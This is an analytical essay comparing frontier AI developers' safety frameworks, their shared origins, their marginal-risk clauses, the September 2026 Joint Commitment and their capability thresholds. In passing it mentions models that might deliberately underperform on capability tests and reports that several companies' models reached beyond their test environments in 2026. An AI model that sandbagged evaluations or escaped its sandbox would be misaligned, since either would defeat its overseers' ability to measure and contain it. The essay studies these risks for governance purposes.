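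Developers also set more of their own limits than companies in other industries usually do. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that emerging AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may even undermine it.

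OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity. It says its best practices reflect "our current learnings" and expects them to change.

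### Expert opinion and measured results

The main objection to the view is that the words "emerging" and "promising" describe what experts think of a practice. A practice could pass the UK paper's test even if nobody had measured its effect on risk, and expert recommendations, however many, would not substitute for that measurement.

Buhl and colleagues, who are researchers at the institute, write that nobody yet knows how to construct a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They do not know how far developers can rely on capability evaluations, whether testers are bringing out a model's full abilities, or whether future models might deliberately underperform. A developer needs good answers to all of these questions before it can be confident that a model is below a threshold.

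Supporters of the frameworks reply that a new field has to begin with expert judgement. The Forum acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is immature and that there is little consensus, but says researchers and practitioners have "nonetheless started to align" on some early practices. Where scientists disagree about a risk, it recommends consulting a range of experts and discussing the disagreement openly. Developers will keep releasing models in the meantime, and a practice that most experts favour is probably better than none. Biosafety officers, too, presumably had to assign organisms to levels before they had good data on how well the levels worked.

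Expert judgement is a good reason to adopt the practices, but relying on it weakens the original claim, because a practice can be the best one available without having proved sound. The convergence would be good evidence of safety only if the practices had proved sound. Developers can test some of these judgements without waiting for a disaster. For example, they can check whether a version of a model that refuses less shows abilities that tests of the released version miss, though this would not tell them how much the framework as a whole reduces the risk.

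Expert judgement can also go out of date quickly. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress in AI had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems", especially because risks now arise while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. A field that is still learning would need such corrections, but they make it hard to argue that the practices of 2025 had already proved sound.

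## The view that developers copied each other and the same advisers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the acknowledgements and footnotes of their first frameworks to credit some of the people and documents they had drawn on, and the same few names recur. This is good documentary evidence that developers borrowed from one another. It is harder to tell how much of the agreement this borrowing explains, since a company can read a rival's framework and still adopt a rule for its own good reasons.

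### From METR's proposal to the Paris deadline

Anthropic published its framework a week before METR published its proposal, but the idea was METR's, as Anthropic's announcement acknowledged. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and METR were developing. It thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration", and consulted METR and Christiano on its tests of whether a model could replicate itself. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

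Governments were involved from the beginning. Anthropic also named emerging policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US as models, and METR's proposal cited a speech on responsible scaling by the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Anthropic and OpenAI had both made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic noted that its safeguards for existing models overlapped substantially with those commitments, and OpenAI later presented its framework as one way of meeting them. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from these commitments, which predate all of the frameworks.

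The UK's summit in autumn 2023 gave the idea a wider audience. On 26 October, OpenAI (2023) said in an update for the summit that it was developing its Preparedness Framework. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", linked to METR's proposal, and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

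Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework on 17 May 2024 and said it followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the UK government's term. The first footnote of the *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the UK guidance, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind also thanked METR for its expertise and used RAND's security levels to describe its own. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the company planned to discuss the framework at the Seoul summit the following week.

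Signatories of the Seoul text agreed to much the same elements that METR had proposed eight months earlier. METR's "limits" became thresholds, its "protections" became mitigations, and its planned pause became a promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model. Testing and accountability appear in both. METR found that three of the sixteen original signatories already had detailed frameworks. The other thirteen now had a list of what to write and a deadline. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, gives that deadline as the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Pistillo also points out that seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024, and that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for the core elements of the existing frameworks.

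METR made it easier for developers to write safety frameworks. Its August 2024 comparison quoted passages that expanded on the high-level aims of the Seoul commitments. On its *Published company policies* page, METR also offers to advise developers and links to two example frameworks it has written, one of them for companies that have not reached the frontier. METR calls them illustrative and does not recommend that companies adopt them.

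Two of the older developers revised or reported on their work that month, both just before the summit. Google DeepMind (2025) issued the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 4 February. Three days later, OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) described how the company was meeting its promises, mainly by citing its 2023 framework. By the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, in September 2025, the footnote of influences also included the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports.

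### Similar wording in the early frameworks

Some of the similarities extend to specific phrases. In September 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as, for example, "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Three months later, OpenAI defined it as "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. Neither company explained why it chose that amount. Two companies working separately could easily have chosen tens of billions, or no sum at all, so the match is fairly good evidence of borrowing or a common source.

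A second pair concerns a model's ability to spread without human help. METR, which specialised in testing for this, described it as the capacity of AI agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves" and adapt to new challenges. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model capable of "autonomously acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain additional copies of itself". The company had cited METR's proposal and thanked METR for its help, so the threat model very likely came from METR.

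Other matches are much weaker evidence of copying. To judge how much danger a model adds, Anthropic compared it with "search engines and textbooks" and OpenAI with "textbooks, search engines", but these are the obvious places to look for information without a chatbot. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both distinguished between helping an expert create a new biological threat and helping someone with little training create a known one. A biosecurity specialist might well make this distinction without seeing either document, because a novice mainly lacks knowledge that already exists, while an expert needs help to go beyond it.

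The early frameworks also differed in design. Anthropic placed a whole model at one safety level. OpenAI rated each risk, including persuasion, separately on a four-step scale from low to critical. Google DeepMind set individual thresholds in four areas and had separate scales for weight security and deployment mitigations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the general idea and some of the details, but each developed its own way of applying it.

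### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists have long studied why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. The best-known account is by DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, an article first published in 1983. They argue that the state and the professions have become more important than market competition in making organisations alike. Managers who are trying to change their organisations for sensible reasons can end up making them more similar. DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes:

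- **Coercive.** Organisations respond to pressure from governments and others on whom they depend.
- **Mimetic.** When their goals are unclear or their technology is poorly understood, organisations imitate others that seem successful or legitimate.
- **Normative.** People with the same training and professional contacts bring the same ideas of good practice to different employers.

Any of these processes can spread a practice that works no better than the alternatives. DiMaggio and Powell also expected early adopters of a practice to be hoping to perform better and later ones to be seeking legitimacy.

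There is strong evidence that government pressure affected when companies published their frameworks, and weaker evidence that it affected what the frameworks contain. Frameworks and updates appeared around the summits in the UK, Seoul and Paris. But before the first laws took effect, no government could penalise a company for having no framework, and several Seoul signatories never published one. The Seoul text also left companies free to define their own thresholds, so it can explain why a framework has a section on thresholds but not why two companies' thresholds resemble each other.

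Imitation under uncertainty fits the original three developers well. Anthropic compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it", OpenAI called its risk levels speculative, and Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory and based on preliminary research. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies to look to one another in these conditions, and the citations show that they did. The explanation fits the later companies only moderately well. Many of them may have been following the Seoul text or METR's excerpts rather than a particular rival, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the available documents.

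Shared professional training, taken literally, fits least well, because frontier AI safety has no licence and no standard course of study that a company's safety staff must complete. But the field has a small circle of organisations whose members advise developers, assess their frameworks and write guidance. METR is the clearest example. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, shows another link. It compared Anthropic's framework with the UK government's guidance, and Marie Buhl, a co-author, later led the UK paper on emerging practices. If the mechanism includes networks like this one, the evidence for it is strong, at least for the first three frameworks.

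Later work in sociology gives two reasons for caution. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that three decades of research had focused on convergence and neglected how institutions diverge. Someone who looks only for similarities among the frameworks could likewise miss xAI's numerical limits or Nvidia's scoring system. The review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* points out that researchers often confused the spread of a practice with the similarity that may result. The idea of a safety framework could spread to twelve companies without making their rules alike.

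### How company frameworks and laws developed together

The most detailed argument for a common origin comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report on regulation by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It compares nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them.

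CSIS concludes that US and EU texts on governing frontier AI evolved together between the autumn of 2023 and 2025, through parallel processes with many of the same participants. It thinks their similarity is unlikely to be due to the "Brussels effect", in which other countries and companies adopt EU standards. It regards President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. The order's computing-power threshold for identifying the largest models became the reference point for most of the state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators.

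The report names two people involved in both the EU's code and California's debate over AI policy. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, publicly supported California's Senate Bill 1047. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, Bengio began chairing the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the California governor's report on frontier AI policy. Many of the same civil society groups took part in both the EU process and the state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropic funders. Largely the same companies also gave their views, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

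This is good evidence that developers did not arrive at the public texts independently. It also complicates the idea that the pressure came from outside, since companies helped shape the rules they were later pressed to follow. For example, CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of several weeks of negotiation with AI firms.

But people who help write a text don't necessarily decide what it says. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", yet the final EU code sometimes lets a developer do without outside evaluators. CSIS relies mainly on dates and lists of participants, and does not trace particular clauses from one person or group to another. Its two named examples also worked on public rules and reports, not company frameworks. METR is a better example of a direct link to the companies, as is Mehta, whom Google DeepMind thanked for contributing to its first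 framework.

The choice of texts also makes some of the agreement unsurprising. CSIS picked Anthropic's proposal over other companies' documents because Anthropic had written it to inform the debate on such bills. The bills may resemble the proposal only because it influenced them, as Anthropic hoped.

### Distinguishing copying from separate discovery

Developers published their frameworks around summits and after earlier frameworks had become public. If they had discovered the practices separately, they would probably have published at different times, as their own models and tests gave them reason to. The timing therefore favours copying, but not decisively, because it is better evidence of what prompted a company to publish than of where it found its ideas. All the developers were also watching the same rapid progress in AI, which could have led them to similar conclusions at about the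 same time.

Shared wording is better evidence of a common source when the subject itself doesn't explain it. Shared mentions of biological weapons are weak evidence, since any careful list of severe risks would include them. The shared figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is stronger evidence, as is the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" in both OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks. These details show that some text has a common source, but they are too few, given the length of the documents, to show that companies copied entire frameworks.

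The clearest sign of uncritical copying would be a company adopting a practice that made no sense for its business. There are few obvious cases of this. Cohere, Magic and Nvidia all departed from the common pattern and seem to have taken only the parts that suited them. But a good fit doesn't rule out copying, because a smaller company could have borrowed from METR's draft for developers behind the frontier and ended up with a framework that suited it reasonably well.

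The evidence that developers copied the basic structure is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they copied every rule. The twelve frameworks represent far fewer than twelve independent judgements about whether to have thresholds, tests and matching safeguards at all.

### When copying spreads knowledge

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that good practice often spreads by copying. If one hospital tests a surgical checklist and finds that fewer patients die, other hospitals have good reason to adopt it rather than invent their own. Their agreement would rest on the first hospital's result.

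The reply holds only if someone measured the result, the copying hospitals are similar enough to the first, and they keep the parts that made the checklist work. The first condition is especially hard to meet. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a study of how companies chose investment banks to advise on acquisitions, distinguished copying what is common, copying certain kinds of companies, and copying what had worked. Companies did all three, but they kept copying what had worked only when the outcomes were highly salient. When they were more uncertain, they copied common practices more but did not copy successful ones more. Safety frameworks have difficulty meeting the first condition because a catastrophe that a framework prevented is hard to observe.

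Useful experience did spread between developers, as METR had hoped. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its framework in light of "the lessons we've learned over the last year" and said that risk governance should be "exportable". A company writing its first framework for the Paris deadline could draw on that experience, though it could mostly learn whether the procedures were practical, not how much they reduced the risk.

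Uniformity may also have some value of its own. Pistillo argues that frameworks differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them, and recommends that standards bodies define common measures of the simpler skills that lead up to a dangerous capability. If developers adopted the same measures, outsiders could compare their results more easily, even if nobody yet knew where the thresholds should be.

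The hospital comparison works best for the security of model weights, where developers can borrow tested methods from ordinary cybersecurity. It works much less well for capability thresholds. When Anthropic published the first framework, it called the commitments its "current best guess". Companies that later adopted similar thresholds were copying that guess, along with whatever its first users had since learned about applying it.

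## The view that the shared text is the least every developer would accept

When many rivals have to sign the same text, any one of them can refuse, so the text can contain only what the most reluctant company will accept. A commitment that every developer makes is therefore likely to require little of them. It may still be a good commitment, but unanimous agreement does not show that it is.

Suppose six companies are negotiating how long outside experts should test a model before its release. Five would accept thirty days, and the sixth would accept none. If all six have to sign, they can drop the subject or find wording that suits everyone, such as testing "as appropriate". A seventh company could weaken the text further but not strengthen it, because the sixth would still refuse. The Seoul commitments use "as appropriate" for assessing risks during training.

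CSIS comes to a similar judgement about the nine laws, bills and voluntary texts it compared. It calls the most widely accepted measures, such as publishing a framework and assessing risks, the "minimum common denominator" on which the parties could agree. To support its doubts about these measures, it cites poor grades from outside raters, such as SaferAI's rating of companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. The grades are evidence that developers' practices are weak, but not that bargaining made them weak, since the cause could also be that the field is young.

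Companies write their own frameworks, so no rival can veto what goes into them. METR found that only three of nine elements appear in all twelve frameworks, but this is weak evidence that the shared text is the least every developer would accept. The count is low partly because Cohere's framework has only four of the elements, so no more than four could have appeared in all twelve, whatever the other eleven contained. Agreement is also much closer among the leading developers. Better evidence for this view comes from passages in which a company makes its own safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

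### Clauses that refer to competitors

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. Developers often use marginal risk because it is easier to measure than total risk, and this is generally sensible. A marginal-risk clause uses competitors' models as the baseline. If a rival has released a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, the company may relax its own safeguards on the grounds that doing so adds little risk.

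Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, found explicit or implicit references to this idea in six of the thirteen frameworks then published. (Their total includes Shanghai AI Lab, which is not on METR's list.) The six differ a good deal:

- **Anthropic**, in version 2.2 of its policy, said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
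- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival.
- **Google DeepMind** may lower its security levels if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.
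- **Meta** treats a model as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model.
- **Microsoft and Amazon** compare a model with tools that are already available. Microsoft's comparison includes models whose weights anyone can download, and Amazon's might.

The count of six is therefore generous, since only the first three companies describe lowering a safeguard because of a rival. But Meta's definition may have the largest effect. If two companies had equally dangerous models and both used that definition, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

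These clauses are newer than the frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. It broadened the exception in October 2024. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause, and both companies added one in the first four months of 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included one in their first frameworks, published in February 2025. METR's nine elements do not capture this convergence, which fits better than the counts do with the idea that reluctant companies set the minimum. Developers might also have added the clauses because they learned from experience that some safeguards achieve little if no rival has them.

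Other industries seldom reason this way. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This principle also compares risks, but it does so to hold newcomers to a standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

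### How safeguards could fall without anyone breaking a rule

To use such a clause properly, a company has to make three judgements, none of them easy.

A company first has to decide whether a rival's model has passed a capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on public claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

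Next, it has to decide whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and testing the released model may not reveal them all, so an outsider is likely to underestimate them.

Finally, it has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this requires that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The argument is even weaker for other risks. Bad medical advice, for example, does more harm as more people receive it. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the chance of escape.

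Errors in the second judgement can accumulate. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, each blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and both have a clause like OpenAI's. A cannot see all of B's safeguards and estimates that B blocks only 90, so it lowers its own figure to 91, which it believes is still more protective. B then tests A's model, misses some safeguards in the same way, estimates 86, and lowers its own figure to 87. Each company has announced a small change that it thought harmless, and neither has broken its framework. Both models are now less safe, although neither company started with weak safeguards, and the process could repeat if A measures B again.

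If both companies could measure strictness accurately, OpenAI's rule would stop the decline, because only the stricter company could relax and it would have to remain stricter than the other. Anthropic's version 2.2 had no such limit. A company using that clause could have become less strict than its rival, which would then have had grounds to relax too.

Even with perfect measurement, OpenAI's rule lets everyone else lower their safeguards to just above those of the weakest relevant developer, even if that developer has signed nothing. DeepSeek, for example, had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it. A company that would never have accepted the Seoul text could therefore lead those that did to weaken their safeguards.

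Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons a safeguard and the rest quickly follow. In the slower version, which they compare to a frog in gradually heating water, many companies each add a small amount of risk and nobody notices the total. They consider both plausible, but they argue from what the clauses allow and give no example of a company that has used one.

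The brief proposes few specific limits. It recommends against accepting the approach as best practice without significant analysis and public discussion, and it leaves remedies to later briefs. It also suggests that a regulator or another body could monitor total risk, which no single company is well placed to do. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned of "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their use of marginal risk. For now, OpenAI's own conditions are the most detailed limits.

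### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most recent text that several leading developers have signed together is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

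The document is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four points:

- Each company has internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
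- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

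Much of this fits the view that shared texts require little. None of the four points sets a capability threshold or specifies when a company must stop. The Seoul commitments did both, at least in outline. Most of the signatories had already promised some kind of oversight, such as Anthropic's outside reviews and Nvidia's independent committee.

But the external auditor is a substantial addition. The Seoul text let each company decide whether outsiders would take part, and legislators in California and New York had dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills. If the need for unanimity always kept out whatever companies found burdensome, the shared text would not include an auditor. The auditor's value depends on what it examines, because one that checks only whether a company's controls work as intended could approve controls that were too weak to begin with.

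On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and promised that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them.

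### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the six signatories have been planning something more ambitious. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

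The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that, as of late September, they hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

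FINRA answers to a federal agency, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The three AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order got too little support within the administration. Without oversight or compulsory membership, a company that disliked a standard could presumably leave or never join. Three companies can probably agree on stricter rules than six could, but those rules would cover fewer developers.

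Some rivals object to the plan itself. Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it. About two weeks later, the six companies signed the Joint Commitment, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted. If both reports are right, an opponent of the more ambitious plan wrote the text that everyone could accept, as we would expect if this view were correct. But a company could oppose the plan because its competitors would write the rules, not because the rules would be strict. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

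### What a common floor leaves companies free to do

Defenders of shared texts can reply that these texts set only a minimum. A company that signs a short list of commitments can do much more on its own, and several have. G42's framework, for example, has much firmer rules for halting than the Seoul text required. CSIS, despite its judgement about the common denominator, does not think that support for a light text shows a wish to minimise safety. Companies may instead want to make decisions that suit their own products and business models.

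The best example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and Anthropic limited access to a group of vetted organisations. No authority could have forced this decision. CSIS also uses the case to argue the opposite, since another developer might have decided differently for commercial reasons.

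Companies also have selfish reasons to go beyond the shared minimum. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and skilled staff, and can prepare a company for future regulation. A company that lowers a safeguard might also increase its legal exposure, because it would struggle to claim later that a danger it once guarded against was unforeseeable.

The minimum that every developer accepts can also rise. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Joint Commitment was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the document a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. The move from optional outside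 involvement at Seoul to an external auditor in 2026 is modest evidence of such a rise. Over the same period, however, developers added marginal-risk clauses and several weakened their promises to pause. Companies seem to have become more willing to accept inspection but less willing to accept limits that might slow them relative to rivals.

### Whether going further alone makes people safer

Some of the companies' own statements count against the idea that individual effort makes up for a low shared minimum. Google DeepMind's framework describes its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. OpenAI's clause likewise says that a rival's unprotected model could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. The companies are describing a collective action problem, in which all would benefit if everyone took a precaution, but each gains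 little by taking it alone.

How far they are right depends on the risk. A determined attacker who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model that is good enough, so a strict company does little to stop them once a rival offers a comparable model. Withholding Mythos could keep its abilities from attackers only until someone else released a similar model, and OpenAI had developed Astra within months.

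For accidents and loss of control, a developer's own safeguards matter whatever its rivals do. If a company prevents its model from breaking into other people's systems, there is one fewer model doing so. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all reported in 2026 that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The collective action argument therefore gives a company much less reason to wait for its rivals here.

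A company might refuse to promise a pause alone but accept one that bound all of its competitors. The texts that companies sign voluntarily may therefore contain less than they would accept as a binding rule, and less than they think safety requires. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally sought federal oversight for their standards body, which is some evidence of this, although large companies can also gain from rules that they help to write, as Gomez's complaint suggests.

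## How much agreement remains below the headings

Developers' thresholds agree in substance to the extent that they match on whom the model helps, the baseline for measuring that help, how severe the harm must be, and what the developer must do when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft agree fairly well about who should not get help with a biological weapon. They agree less about baselines and cyberattacks, and least about the most dangerous models.

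### Biological weapons

The table compares the levels at which the five companies call for stronger safeguards against ordinary attackers with a known weapon. Anthropic's entry comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which METR's index still listed as the latest in November 2026. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks, and those for Meta and Microsoft come from passages METR quoted in December 2025.

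| Company and level | Who gets help | Baseline | Harm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "non-novel" weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones, including misuse filters and security controls |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before deployment, and security controls during development |
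| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Meta, critical | Low- and moderate-skill actors, for known medium-impact weapons | Whether this model "uniquely" enables the attack | A catastrophic outcome | Stop development if mitigation fails |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled actors, such as people with a science or engineering education | Tools already available | Known weapons | The rating informs decisions about mitigations and deployment |

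The people in the second column are much the same across the frameworks. OpenAI calls a science graduate a "novice" and Microsoft calls the same person "medium-skilled", but both companies want stronger safeguards before a model can help that person make a known weapon. Google DeepMind refers to people's resources instead of their education, but this probably covers a similar group.

The baselines differ more. OpenAI's stays fixed at 2021, so a new model does not look safer just because competing models have improved. Google DeepMind's has nearly the same effect. Under Meta's marginal-risk clause, a new model can look safer for that reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Meta's three levels as release, do not release, and stop development. According to that summary, Meta would still hold back a model that gave significant help without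 uniquely enabling an attack.

How the companies have applied these thresholds is better evidence of agreement than the wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects several of their decisions. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic had done much the same at its own lower threshold with Claude Opus 4. Both companies chose the cautious option, so they agreed in practice. In November 2025 Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that it had not reached uplift level 1. These were different models, so the decisions do not prove that the companies would have disagreed about the same one.

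Anthropic has struggled to apply its own wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower threshold. The upper threshold, for new kinds of weapon, covered "significant help" to expert-backed teams, and Anthropic thought that, read literally, many existing models already gave such help. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold in the sense it intended, and said it would probably revise the text.

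Anthropic revised its weapons threshold on 26 May. Under the current wording, a model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) on a well-funded team trying to design and use a new weapon. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic said the change made the threshold better match the threat it had in mind. That may well be right, but the new wording also requires a model to be more capable before the threshold applies, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic clarified the threshold or relaxed it.

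OpenAI's Critical level similarly covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Google DeepMind has no second level for these weapons.

### Cyberattack

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that thresholds for these threats can be hard to set and evaluate. The members' frameworks support both points.

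OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. OpenAI's Critical level covers much stronger attacks that need no human help and target well-defended systems. Google DeepMind has a single level, for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Meta describes particular outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Microsoft focuses on significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, and it sorts models into four levels.

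Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 left the matter undecided, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question. None of the four later versions restored it. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

A comparison limited to the voluntary policies would overstate Anthropic's disagreement with the other developers about cyberattack, because Anthropic also addresses the risk elsewhere. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for California's Senate Bill 53, covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities, as Anthropic explained shortly before the law took effect. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would make offensive cyber operations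 one of four risks that developers must test for. The company also runs cyber safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic clearly regards the danger as serious, but in its voluntary policy, which sets out what it considers best practice, it has not committed itself to a level of cyber capability that calls for stronger safeguards.

### Converting the thresholds to expected harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm would follow. Comparing them requires a way to estimate how much harm a given ability would lead to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes one, aiming for a common minimum that outsiders could check and any company could exceed.

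For each kind of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success:

*E[H] = N × P × h*

This is calculated with and without AI, and the differences are added up across all kinds of attack. The result then depends on how the developer releases the model. The paper gives public access through an API (a connection for other companies' software) an exposure of 1. Access for vetted customers has a lower value, and open weights can have a higher one, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A single threshold could therefore require different precautions for the same model, depending on how it is released.

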